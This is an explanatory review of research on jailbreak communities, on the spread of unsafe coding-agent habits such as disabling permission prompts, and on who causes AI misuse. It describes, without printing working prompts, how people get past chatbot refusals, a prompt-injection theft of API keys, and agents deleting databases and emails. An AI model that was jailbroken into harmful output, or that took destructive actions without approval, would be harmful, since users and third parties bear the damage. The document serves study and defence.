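*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023; published in PLOS One in 2025) is based on interviews in December 2022 and January 2023 with 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. The researchers first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) and a person who did inventory at a weed farm. A few worked on professional red teams, which attack a product on its maker's behalf to find its weaknesses.

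The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from what people say instead of testing an existing one. They let interviewees describe the activity in their own words because it did not yet have an agreed name. They labelled more than 2,000 passages from almost 27 hours of video, grouped the labels into 16 categories and worked out how the categories were related. They stopped recruiting when new interviews added little. One interviewee joined them to help with the analysis, bringing an insider's knowledge but perhaps also sympathy for the people being studied.

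Most interviewees jailbroke models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One would wonder whether a model would do something, then "get trapped for an hour or two" trying to make it do so. Another asked, "Does it need a purpose?" Some made a game of it, trying to get a chatbot to suggest cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead. One person set such challenges for friends and family.

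Many people who shared jailbreaks were also worried about safety. One wanted the public to see that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have the technology under control. They disagreed about which harms mattered. Several cared little about offensive text that only the person who asked for it would see. The most common concerns included misinformation and automated hacking.

Status and work also came up in the interviews. One interviewee had reached about 100,000 people with a joke ChatGPT had written. A former improv comedian saw publishing the results and replying to the audience as part of the game. Another hoped someone would hire them to do this for a living.

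The group had unwritten norms. Interviewees were careful to credit other people's prompts, and one stressed that most of the examples in their well-known blog post came from others. They also assumed that people should share what they found. Only one recalled any criticism for publicising jailbreaks, on a single occasion. Another thought the active core was perhaps a dozen people on Twitter, who played with each other's ideas like improvisers.

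Inie and colleagues concluded that the activity is non-malicious, but their method made it hard to conclude anything else. They studied people who shared openly and recommended each other, and they included the absence of malice in their definition of red teaming. They acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to confess to crimes. The sample was also mostly male, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners they approached agreed to take part. The study is good evidence that these motives exist, but not of how common each one is, because the researchers deliberately avoided counting. It also provides little evidence about people who took up jailbreaking after the novelty had worn off.

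### Trying is common, publishing is not

Many ordinary users have tried to get round a refusal. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a June and July 2024 survey of 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter (231 people) had tried at least once to get something the chatbot had refused. Only people who remembered a refusal were asked this question, and about two-thirds of those who answered it had tried.

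The definition was broad enough to include very mild behaviour. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another was sure the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. The motives were evenly spread, with 129 people wanting to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanting entertainment and 120 wanting particular information, and 103 people gave more than one reason. Wanting information is a more practical motive than most of those in the earlier interviews, where people often treated getting a forbidden answer as a game.

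Men were more likely than women to have tried to get past a refusal, and so were people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about chatbots. The newest and the longest-standing users both did it more than those in between, so early adoption made no clear difference. Trying to get past a refusal is therefore a poor way to identify enthusiast power users. Publishing the method is probably a better sign, but the survey had no question about that.

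A few people have motives that neither study covers. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) argues that social media users can jailbreak suspected bot accounts during an argument to expose them to everyone else involved, and treats this as a kind of peace building.

### Who published jailbreaks in 2023

The best count of people who publish jailbreaks is three years old. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on the chat service Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in two public datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly from the labels users had given them. Three people who checked a sample of 400 prompts by hand agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

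The 131 jailbreak "communities" for which the study is often cited are groups of similar prompts, not groups of people. The researchers measured how much editing it would take to turn each prompt into each of the others, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find clusters in the resulting network. Prompts from two strangers who had copied the same text would therefore fall in the same community.

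About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters involved two accounts sharing prompts in two places and lasted 42 days. The larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and adapt jailbreaks that prove effective, and that the rest soon disappear.

Few accounts shared jailbreaks for long. Of the 7,308 that shared prompts of any kind, 803 shared a jailbreak, and 79% of those did so only once. Only 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days. They averaged nine each, or about 250 of the 1,405 jailbreaks if none overlapped. The most prolific, on Discord, refined and posted 36 over 250 days and moved on to newer models as companies released them. These 28 fit the description of enthusiast power users well, whereas the hundreds who posted once may have had only a passing interest. One person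 can hold several accounts, so the 28 may belong to fewer than 28 people.

The places where people shared jailbreaks also changed. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord accounted for most of the jailbreaks in every month. From September, more than three-quarters came from websites, mainly FlowGPT. Users there could publish a jailbreak and a model together as a ready-made service, so visitors no longer had to join a forum or even copy a prompt. The researchers reported this to FlowGPT, whose security team began an investigation.

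These figures cover only the places where the researchers looked, which included three Reddit forums and six Discord servers that they found by searching for "ChatGPT". They could not see private groups that didn't advertise themselves. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts on public sites, so that developers wouldn't notice them. One cluster of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. So not everyone followed the norm of open sharing that Inie and colleagues found among the people they interviewed.

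### Why published jailbreaks stopped lasting

The models in that study are long out of date, and so is much of what it found about how well the prompts worked. In 2023, the five most effective prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days. By that November, a new version of ChatGPT had cut the success rate of most tested prompts to below 10%, although the researchers could still get past its defences.

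Chat logs show an earlier step in the same direction. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations, and collected about a million of them between April 2023 and May 2024. The share of toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) found the same drop in these logs but little change in the toxicity of users' messages, so people were still asking for toxic content but getting it less often.

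More recent evidence suggests that most published jailbreaks now fail. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study that monitored online communities, found that 43% of the jailbreaks it collected had appeared first on Discord. On commercial models, prompts from Discord worked 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from GitHub 1.3%. These averages include many prompts that never worked, and a few of the others could still work very well. Developers can also respond faster than they could in 2023, because retraining a separate safety classifier takes much less time than retraining the model it protects.

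*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, reports widespread frustration among members since late 2024. Members find it increasingly hard to get working jailbreaks, and most of those they do find last from a few days to a week.

### Sexual content and its victims

Much of the demand for jailbreaks is for sexual content. In the logs Zhao and colleagues published, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged were sexual. That share is probably higher than it would be among ChatGPT users in general. As *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out, the service that collected the logs was free and needed no account, which may have attracted people who wanted explicit or prohibited material.

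Users of companion chatbots have a similar complaint. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined Reddit posts about Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Some users were upset when characters turned sexual unprompted, but far more were frustrated that the filters were too strict, and some of them asked for jailbreak advice. The company had presumably tightened the filters because so many of its users were minors. Most people in this position are customers who want a more explicit story than the product's rules allow, and they have no interest in AI safety or hacking.

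Unlike an explicit story about invented characters, a fake image of a real woman has an obvious victim. In December 2025, The Star (2025) reported on a Wired investigation into a Reddit forum where users swapped ways of making Google's Gemini undress women in photographs. One person posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another user posted the result. Reddit removed both the request and the image after Wired alerted it. The exchange was much like one in any hobbyist community, with one person asking for help and another showing what they could do, but the woman in the picture had not agreed to it.

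### Forum closures

On 18 December 2025, Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the largest of the public forums, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The forum had more than 229,000 members, compared with about 13,500 when Shen and colleagues studied it two years earlier. Most members probably only read posts, since in 2023 the researchers could extract prompts from only 183 accounts, little more than 1% of the membership.

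Reddit cited its rule against interfering with the normal use of the site, but gave members no warning and did not explain the details. The dates suggest that this may also have been the forum in Wired's investigation, which would have given Reddit a much more specific reason to act. Other platforms were also becoming stricter. PiunikaWeb reported that GitHub was removing collections of jailbreaks, and that X's new terms, due to take effect in January 2026, would forbid jailbreaking and let the company close the accounts of people who did it.

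Within hours, members were regrouping on Discord, and some began moving their prompts to decentralised platforms that no single company controls. Telegram also hosts jailbreaking groups. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* links to 404 Media's report on one that targeted Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the forum's 229,000 followers moved elsewhere. Casual readers are the most likely to have dropped out, because they have to find and join a new group, while the few who write jailbreaks have a strong reason to make the effort. A closure could therefore shrink the audience considerably without greatly reducing the supply of jailbreaks. It also makes the remaining activity harder for developers and researchers to watch.

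### Unpaid testers or suppliers?

Jailbreakers who defend what they do often describe it as free testing, and developers have made use of it. Inie and colleagues note that the jailbreak collections of a few very active users quickly became a resource for the companies whose models those users attacked. A member of one professional red team told them that the team had first used an academic framework, then started over and done what people on Twitter were doing.

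Published jailbreaks can also help build defences. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on jailbreaks that people had shared during 2023, mixed with harmless requests. Many of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where visitors uploaded prompts and voted on whether they worked. A detector trained only on the first month's examples missed about 4% of the jailbreaks that followed. When the researchers retrained it every week on its own judgements, with no new labels from people, it missed 0.3% and wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand. The flow of requests was partly simulated, and nobody in it was trying to fool the detector, so a detector in real use would probably do worse.

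A public post can serve as a test report, but it reaches everyone else at the same time as the developer. A private report, such as one to a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for finding flaws), gives the developer time to respond before anyone else learns of the problem. The Discord members who asked others to keep their prompts off public sites were sharing flaws with each other while hiding them from the people who could fix them.

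JailbreakChat also specialised in *universal jailbreaks*, which unblock a whole class of harmful outputs rather than one narrow behaviour. These are the main reason to worry about sharing, whatever the sharer's motives, because if someone shares a jailbreak they found to make a chatbot swear, others can use it to get help with fraud.

Other people do use the jailbreaks that these communities publish. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreaks in the chat logs they studied were exact copies of prompts circulating online. They counted 9,845 uses of the seven most common, from at most 1,297 users. Those users were well under 1% of the roughly 205,000 in the data, but they averaged more than seven uses each. The three prompts whose names openly advertised sexual content accounted for about two-thirds of the uses. The researchers identified users by internet address, which *Adopt ≠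 Adapt* (2026) warns is much less reliable than using a login.

In this data, the typical person who reuses a jailbreak wants pornography. This is only limited reassurance about terrorists and other serious criminals, because the logs come from a free website that told visitors it would publish their conversations, and such people would have good reason to avoid it.

Creo and colleagues compared conversations from ordinary chatbot users with those from more specialised groups, including participants in hacking events at the DEF CON conference. The specialists' jailbreak attempts were barely distinguishable from everyone else's on a dozen measures of text complexity. This could mean that enthusiasts' methods are easy for anyone to copy, or that ordinary users would have come up with much the same thing unaided, in which case publishing jailbreaks helps them less than it seems to. The study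 can't show which is true, because a short and simple prompt may have taken someone weeks to find. The researchers also counted any conversation with toxic messages from the user as a jailbreak attempt, whether or not that person was trying to get past a safeguard.

The evidence on criminals comes from their own forums. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* describes how sellers there used to advertise special models for crime, one of which a forum member dismissed as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Since early 2024, forum members have largely moved from discussing such models to discussing how to jailbreak mainstream ones. So criminals want what hobbyists publish. The uses they described publicly were often unimpressive. Members posted excitedly that a chatbot would discuss illegal things, mostly in very general terms. None of these studies traces a particular jailbreak from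 the hobbyist who published it to a crime that depended on it.

On this evidence, both descriptions of the communities are true, and which one matters more depends on the product. When a company runs the model itself, it can read the forums, update its safeguards and make a published jailbreak useless within days. The product becomes safer, but that doesn't help someone whose picture a stranger altered before the fix. The company can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on one of those copies will keep working on it. Members of the cybercrime forums have begun to share well-established jailbreaks for such models, though they complain that the models are slower and much less capable than commercial ones.

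## Does showing off unsafe use lead others to copy it?

Like a published jailbreak, a video of an agent working through the night without permission prompts can give strangers a method, but it may also convince them that the method is safe enough to try. The worry is that an enthusiast takes a risk, nothing bad happens, and they publish the success, which leads viewers to lower their estimate of the risk and some of them to act on it. Nobody seems to have tested this whole sequence for an AI product. There is some evidence for the separate steps, but much of it comes from research on other subjects.

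### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets, had failed. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan found from the records that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and had consistently followed it. She had expected to find calculating managers who had broken the rules.

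Engineers couldn't check the O-rings during a flight, so they waited for the shuttle to return, worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it. The fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Before the last launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying below 53°F (12°C) but had too little data to persuade the managers. It was 36°F (2°C) at lift-off. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan's conclusion that engineers and managers together found a way to "carry on as if nothing was wrong" despite continual evidence of a problem.

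Vaughan's theory fits online demonstrations only loosely. NASA was a single organisation with shared records, and the people who got used to the faulty seals knew about the damage. People watching a video don't follow a common procedure and may never hear about any damage that results. Vaughan also blamed production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture, which have no obvious equivalent among strangers watching YouTube. Her theory applies better to a software team that gradually stops reading permission prompts because of deadlines.

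The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI agents in a 2025 essay. In his review of the year in language models, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) summarises Rehberger's argument that the longer people get away with running these systems insecurely, the closer they come to a Challenger disaster of their own. Although luck doesn't in itself make the next session more dangerous, people who have been lucky may give an agent more access and leave it alone for longer, so an accident could do more damage.

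Willison is a good example of the problem, as he says himself. He runs agents in YOLO mode "all the time" despite being "deeply aware of the risks", and it hasn't hurt him yet. A clean record is weak evidence of safety when accidents are rare. If one session in 1,000 ended in disaster, someone who had completed 500 sessions would still have a 61% chance of having avoided one. Willison is also the kind of respected early adopter whom Rogers would expect others to follow, though he warns readers about the risks when he describes what he does.

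### Who posts, and what viewers see

Demonstrations can mislead viewers even if they are all genuine. Suppose 1,000 people take a risk that goes wrong 1% of the time. If the ten who are harmed say nothing and the other 990 post their results, viewers see 990 successes and no failures. Anyone who took this for a complete record could conclude, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below about 0.3%, less than a third of the true figure. The posts would look much the same if the risk were 10%, with 900 successes and still no failures.

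Selective posting can also make a practice look more dangerous than it is. If all ten people whose projects were wrecked post about it, because it makes a good story, but only one in ten of the others posts, viewers see ten failures and 99 successes. The risk then appears to be about 9% instead of 1%. Whether viewers overestimate or underestimate the risk depends on who has a reason to post.

The first testers of Tesla's self-driving beta had several reasons to share successes rather than failures. Tesla warned them in a non-disclosure agreement that many people wanted the company to fail, Vice reported. Most of the testers who declined to be interviewed were afraid of losing access to the beta, and two said they mainly wanted to avoid making Tesla look bad. Galileo Russell, who deleted the video in which his car swerved towards pedestrians, told his viewers that Tesla didn't want testers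 to share every clip.

Some failures were still made public. Kim Paquette, another tester with the same version of the software, posted an 18-minute video in which she had to intervene several times a minute. People also publish accounts of accidents with coding agents, including the 290 reports of misused files. But most of those reports were on GitHub, and someone who watches a demonstration on YouTube may never see them. The example of 990 successes and no failures is therefore an extreme case, but some audiences may see something close to it.

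### Do viewers allow for the selection?

An experiment from outside AI suggests that viewers don't correct for this nearly enough, even though most people know that others like to post their successes. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), participants bet on which of two unnamed company founders was more likely to build a billion-dollar start-up, a college graduate or a dropout. Some participants first saw five successful companies, each with the name of a founder who had graduated. Others saw the same companies with the names of co-founders who had dropped out, and a third group saw no examples.

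The researchers told participants that there were plenty of examples on the other side, and analysed only the 1,317 people who showed that they understood this. Participants could win a dollar for a correct bet. Among those who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 47% of those who had seen no examples and 32% of those who had seen dropouts. So changing which five hand-picked names people saw could shift the share by as much as 55 percentage points. In each group, between 74% and 85% of people were at least fairly confident in their choice.

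All the participants who saw examples also got the caveats, so the experiment can't show how much the caveats helped. A large effect remained despite them, which suggests that the disclaimers enthusiasts put on their videos may not be enough to stop viewers from copying what they see. But participants lost nothing if their bet failed, and most probably knew little about the subject. A programmer deciding whether to turn off permission prompts has more at stake and some experience to go on, so the effect could well be smaller.

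A single clip can also lead a viewer to assume too much about a system. Steve Casner, the NASA researcher, told Vice about a friend who had sent him a video of a Tesla moving over to make room for a motorcycle. Casner agreed that this was impressive, but his friend inferred many other abilities from it. A human driver who notices a motorcycle will usually notice a fire engine too, but software that detects a motorcycle may miss a fire engine.

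### From watching to doing

It is difficult to study whether watching people take risks leads viewers to take risks themselves, because researchers can't ethically put people in real danger. Urschler, Heinrich and colleagues (2019), in *The higher they go the harder they could fall*, found a fairly safe substitute. They randomly assigned people to watch one of two four-minute adverts. One, for an energy drink, showed extreme sports such as motocross and big-wave surfing. The other showed famous footballers doing tricks with a ball.

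Participants then put on a blindfold and walked sideways up a wooden ramp that rose to one metre. They had to stop where they were willing to jump off, though the researchers never made them jump. The researchers treated faster walking and a higher stopping point as signs of risk-taking, and ran the experiment three times.

| Experiment | People analysed | Average walking speed after stunts / football | Average jump height after stunts / football |
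|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 0.10 / 0.07 metres per second | 57.2 / 55.4 cm |
| 2 | 93 | 0.16 / 0.11 metres per second | 71.3 / 60.4 cm |
| 3 | 91 | 0.16 / 0.13 metres per second | 64.7 / 55.5 cm |

People who had watched the stunts walked faster in all three experiments. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations in the first and 0.46 in the third, which psychologists would call medium-sized. The results for jump height were weaker, with no real difference in the first experiment, a clear one in the second, and one in the third that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

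These small experiments used a single pair of adverts and measured behaviour only minutes after people watched them. Urschler and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a car advert showing risky driving had no immediate effect on people's attitudes or their inclination to drive riskily. We can't infer much about how people configure a coding agent from a test with a wooden ramp.

The experiments also do not show why the stunts had an effect. In the third experiment, participants who had watched the stunts chose the risky meaning more often when defining ambiguous words, but this did not explain how they behaved on the ramp. Physical arousal, which the researchers raised in some participants with jumping jacks, did not explain it either. The researchers did not ask how dangerous the jump seemed, so viewers may have taken more risk without thinking the jump was any safer.

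That would fit Willison, who knows the risks of YOLO mode but keeps using it because it makes an agent feel like "a completely different product". Demonstrations may spread a habit mainly by showing its benefits. If so, warning viewers would do little to discourage them, and it would be better to offer them a safer way to get the same benefits.

A wider review, *Psychological effects of risk glorification in the media*, concluded that media that glorify risk influence behaviour, and that active participation has a larger effect than passive viewing. Greitemeyer (2013), in *Exposure to media with prosocial content*, found that people who had played a video game about helping others reported less inclination to drive recklessly than people who had played a neutral game, and a second study found the same effect with music. Both studies relied on self-reports rather than observed driving, but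 they suggest that an influential user who demonstrates good habits might spread those instead.

### Installation guides and driving videos

An installation guide can spread an unsafe setup without changing anyone's view of the risk. Readers copy its commands to get the software working, and may not know that one of them removes a protection. SecureMac's *Basic Briefing* (2026) reports that many early OpenClaw setups, "especially those copied straight from tutorials", left control panels open without a password. This security company's blog post gives no figures and names no tutorials, but it agrees with Cruz's account of users who opened their agents to the internet on the advice of influencers.

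If a popular guide recommended an unusual combination of settings, researchers could check the claim fairly easily by looking at scans of exposed agents to see whether that combination became more common after the guide came out. An increase would be good evidence of copying, because few people would choose the same unusual settings by chance. A copied configuration might also be easier to fix than a bad habit, since correcting the guide would protect everyone who used it afterwards.

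The evidence about videos of hands-free driving is mostly anecdotal. The Delft interviewees had mixed views of what online videos had taught people, and nobody counted how many drivers took their hands off the wheel after watching someone else do it. The best-known early testers seemed fairly careful, so anyone who copied them exactly would have been careful too. But the most important thing to copy is the driver's concentration, and a camera pointed at the road shows what the car does and very little of that concentration.

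### When enthusiasts' habits become features

Enthusiasts can also influence people who have never watched their videos, if a company builds their habits into its product. On 31 December 2022, a Twitter user suggested that drivers with more than 10,000 miles on Full Self-Driving should be able to turn off the "steering wheel nag", the alert to hold the wheel. Elon Musk replied, "Agreed, update coming in Jan." Shepardson (2023) reported that the US regulator, NHTSA, contacted Tesla about the exchange. The Los Angeles Times' *Feds reviewing Elon Musk tweet about disabling Tesla driver monitoring* (2023) described the proposal as applying to owners who were testing the software.

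A threshold of 10,000 miles has the same flaw as the 990 successes. It selects drivers who have gone a long way without a serious crash or a fright bad enough to make them stop. They may be skilled, or they may have been lucky and become complacent, as many experienced Autopilot users did. Later in 2023, NHTSA ordered Tesla to supply information about a mode with looser monitoring. The agency was concerned that drivers might try to activate the mode and then pay less attention.

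Musk later went further, saying in replies to users on X that version 12.4 would remove the nag altogether, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla to Eliminate the Steering Wheel Nag in FSD v12.4*. Someone had proposed this as a privilege for experienced drivers, but now it would be the default for everyone. This doesn't prove that enthusiasts caused the change, because Tesla had its own reasons to want a less annoying product. The cabin camera would also still monitor attention, so the change did not remove all supervision of the driver.

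Coding agents have gone through something similar. OpenAI's Codex has an option to run without approvals or a sandbox, and the option's full name includes the word "dangerously". Willison points out that Codex also accepts "yolo" as a short form. The short form leaves out the warning and makes a risky setting sound like fun.

Companies can also make an enthusiast's habit safer. Willison notes that agents such as Claude Code for web and Codex Cloud run without approvals by default, but they do so on the company's computers, where they can't wipe the user's machine. The user still has to be careful about which passwords and projects the agent can reach. When Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check, it drew on evidence that people were already approving prompts by reflex.

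Product changes are probably the more important of the two channels, because a new default affects everyone who doesn't change it, while a video affects only the viewers it persuades. The effect of a new default is also much easier to trace, because the company knows when it made the change and can measure what users did before and after.

### Do public failures warn people off?

One objection is that people also share disasters, which can serve as warnings. Russell made his video to show the car's progress, but when a critic posted the clip of it swerving towards pedestrians, the reaction on Twitter was overwhelmingly one of horror. Twitter removed the clip from the critic's post after Russell complained, but others had already shared it, including David Zipper, a Harvard fellow who writes about transport. He told Vice that such videos were among the best evidence available that the software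 was dangerous.

It is less clear whether the warning reached the people who needed it. Tesla fans complained that the clip lacked context, and Vice observed that two groups could interpret the same video very differently. Unless testers have some protection from public criticism, it may also lead them to publish fewer failures, as it did with Russell.

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before an attack made headlines and caused real economic harm. Several accidents with agents made headlines in the following months, including Grigorev's deleted database and Yue's deleted emails. Working without permission prompts had still become common by the summer of 2026, though the habit might have spread faster without the headlines. Most of these accidents also involved mistakes rather than attacks, so they didn't really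 test Willison's question.

Failures seem to affect the people directly involved more reliably than they affect an audience. Grigorev and Replit, for example, both added safeguards after their accidents. For an audience, a few failures among many successes may not be enough to discourage risk-taking. The stunt advert in Urschler and colleagues' experiments included some bad motocross crashes, and people who watched it still took more risk. But the experiments didn't test a version without the crashes, so the crashes may still have reduced the effect.

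### A study that would test the chain

A randomised experiment could answer much of this question for coding agents. Researchers would recruit new users and show each person one of four videos. In the first, a skilled user completes a task with auto-approve on and nothing goes wrong. The second shows the same task with permission prompts on. The third shows auto-approve again, but the agent deletes something important. The fourth is unrelated to agents.

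Participants would then estimate the risk of an accident and choose settings for a task in a sandbox. The researchers would plant a dangerous command there, as Anthropic's vendor did, and record who caught it. Comparing the estimates with the settings would show whether people turned off the prompts because they thought it was safe or despite thinking it was dangerous. With participants' consent, the researchers could also follow their settings for a few months, since an effect that disappeared by the next day would hardly matter.

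If 20% of newcomers would choose auto-approve anyway, the experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect a rise to 25% by the usual statistical standards. Urschler and colleagues had fewer than 50 people in each group, and a study of that size could easily miss an effect of five percentage points. With millions of users, an effect that small could still lead tens of thousands of people to turn off their approval prompts.

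A developer could run the trial more cheaply than a university by randomly varying which demonstrations new customers see in its tutorials. For cars, researchers would have to use a driving simulator, because encouraging people to take their hands off the wheel on a real road would endanger others who had not agreed to take part.

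## Are enthusiasts riskier than novices, professionals or criminals?

The answer depends on which of three quantities we compare: harm per use, harm per person, or a group's share of all harm. People often confuse them, and a group can look safe on one and dangerous on another. A simple formula connects the first two:

expected incidents = number of uses × chance of an incident per use

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice and an enthusiast use the same coding agent for a year.

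| | Novice | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 50 | 1,000 |
| Chance of an incident per session | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Expected incidents in the year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one incident | About 10% | About 63% |

The enthusiast is half as likely to have an incident in any one session but should expect ten times as many incidents over the year. If sessions are independent, the enthusiast is between six and seven times as likely to have at least one incident. This ratio is lower than ten because some enthusiasts will have several incidents.

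A group's share of total harm also depends on its size. If the product has 950 such novices and 50 such enthusiasts, the enthusiasts make up 5% of users, run 51% of sessions and account for 34% of incidents (50 out of 145). With only 10 enthusiasts and 990 novices, the enthusiasts' share of incidents falls to 9%.

The right measure of risk depends on the decision. A manager choosing someone for a risky job should look at harm per use, because 20 novices would cause two incidents over the same 1,000 sessions in which an enthusiast would cause one. An insurer covering someone for a year needs to know the harm per person. A developer deciding which group to protect first will care more about each group's share of total harm.

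Incidents also differ in severity. If the enthusiast's average incident does three times as much damage because the agent can reach more files and accounts, the enthusiast is the more harmful of the two even per session. Real values are hard to find. Anthropic's usage data on Claude Code includes the number of sessions but not accidents, while Zhong and colleagues collected accidents without knowing the number of sessions.

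### Novices fail more often, but failure isn't harm

Anthropic's large-scale study of expertise compares novices with more skilled users. A model read each Claude Code session transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise at the task on a five-point scale. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by specifying exactly which accounting rules a program must follow and spotting a case it got wrong.

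The model also judged whether each session succeeded. For "verified" success, Anthropic also required hard evidence, such as passing tests. The researchers then compared sessions from the same month in which people in the same broad type of occupation did similar work, of similar value, on the same subject.

Most of the benefit of expertise came from no longer being a novice. Novice sessions at least partly succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 91 to 92% for sessions by users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, the figures were 60% and about 80%. Working as a programmer mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

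The study rated each user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so some users may have looked like experts because the session went well. It also measured skill at a task, not enthusiasm. It covered about 235,000 people, with fewer than two sessions each on average, so it can't show how anyone changed with practice. People who enjoy experimenting may often count as novices, because they keep trying unfamiliar subjects.

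The study doesn't measure harm, and a failed session may be harmless. Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned only if it failed and the agent had written no code, so the novices who gave up most often may have done little damage. Experts set off more than twice as many actions with each prompt, so an expert's prompt is as safe as a novice's only if each action carries less than half the risk. Experts' actions may well be that much safer, since experts recover from problems more often, but success rates can't show whether they are.

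### Security mistakes

Exposing an API key is a security mistake that only people with some involvement in AI can make. People who build software on a company's model usually need one of these keys, a kind of password that lets their program use the model and lets the company bill them for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who search public code, apps and websites for keys, and the ones they find usually belong to legitimate customers who exposed them by accident. A thief can then run attacks at the customer's expense, and the activity appears to come from the customer.

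Programmers and hobbyists who build their own agents have API keys that can leak, so their enthusiasm exposes them to a kind of accident that people who only chat with Claude can't have. Someone who steals a key may use it to attack strangers. Anthropic also lists OpenClaw installations among the targets of opportunistic attackers. But the company doesn't break down the leaks by customers' experience, so beginners could still leak keys most often per project.

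Criminals also prey on people who want to pay less for AI. One group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole their login details. Heavy users save the most from a discount, so they may be more tempted by such an offer, although Anthropic didn't report who bought it.

### Professionals and their employers

Many enthusiasts are professionals, so a better comparison is between using an agent under an employer's rules and using one without them. An employer can keep backups, deny agents access to customers' records and require a colleague to review code before it goes live. These measures limit the damage even if the worker is no more careful than a hobbyist.

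Mistakes at work can also do more harm. A hobbyist's agent may be able to delete one person's photographs, while a company's agent may be able to delete the records of thousands of customers. Deadlines add pressure, as some programmers told Salerno and colleagues in interviews. Anthropic's own staff, who know its agents well and work under its rules, have also had accidents with them.

Organisations that specialise in AI can also make serious security mistakes. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used prompt injection on an AI vendor's automated test system to obtain the vendor's keys for several companies' models. The vendor had presumably employed professionals to set up that system, but it still left the keys where an outsider could reach them. The criminal then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in about four days.

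Researchers could measure the effect of employers' rules by following the same engineers at work and at home, recording how many accidents they have per session and how much damage each one causes. This would keep the person constant, whereas comparing professionals with hobbyists mixes the effect of the rules with differences in skill, tasks and access.

### The worst documented misuse

The most serious deliberate misuse that AI companies have documented came mainly from organised criminals and state-linked groups. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers scams and political influence campaigns, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) focuses on hacking.

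| Who misused AI | What they used it for | Reported scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspected Russian espionage group | Breaking into government, military and defence-industry accounts | More than 20 organisations targeted | Anthropic |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Stealing companies' data for extortion | Data of about 200 organisations taken through one software provider | Anthropic |
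| Scammers, very likely in Cambodia | Luring men into paying a fake dating service | Probably hundreds of victims a month | OpenAI |
| Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement | Editing reports on efforts to silence critics | A wider effort with at least hundreds of staff | OpenAI |
| Criminal hackers | Finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it | A planned mass attack, which Google may have prevented | Google Threat Intelligence Group |

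More recent reports describe the same kinds of people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers Russian and Iranian campaigns that hid behind false journalists and a think tank. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI to automate and expand their attacks. ITPro describes a case from Google's research in which a financially motivated attacker planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours.

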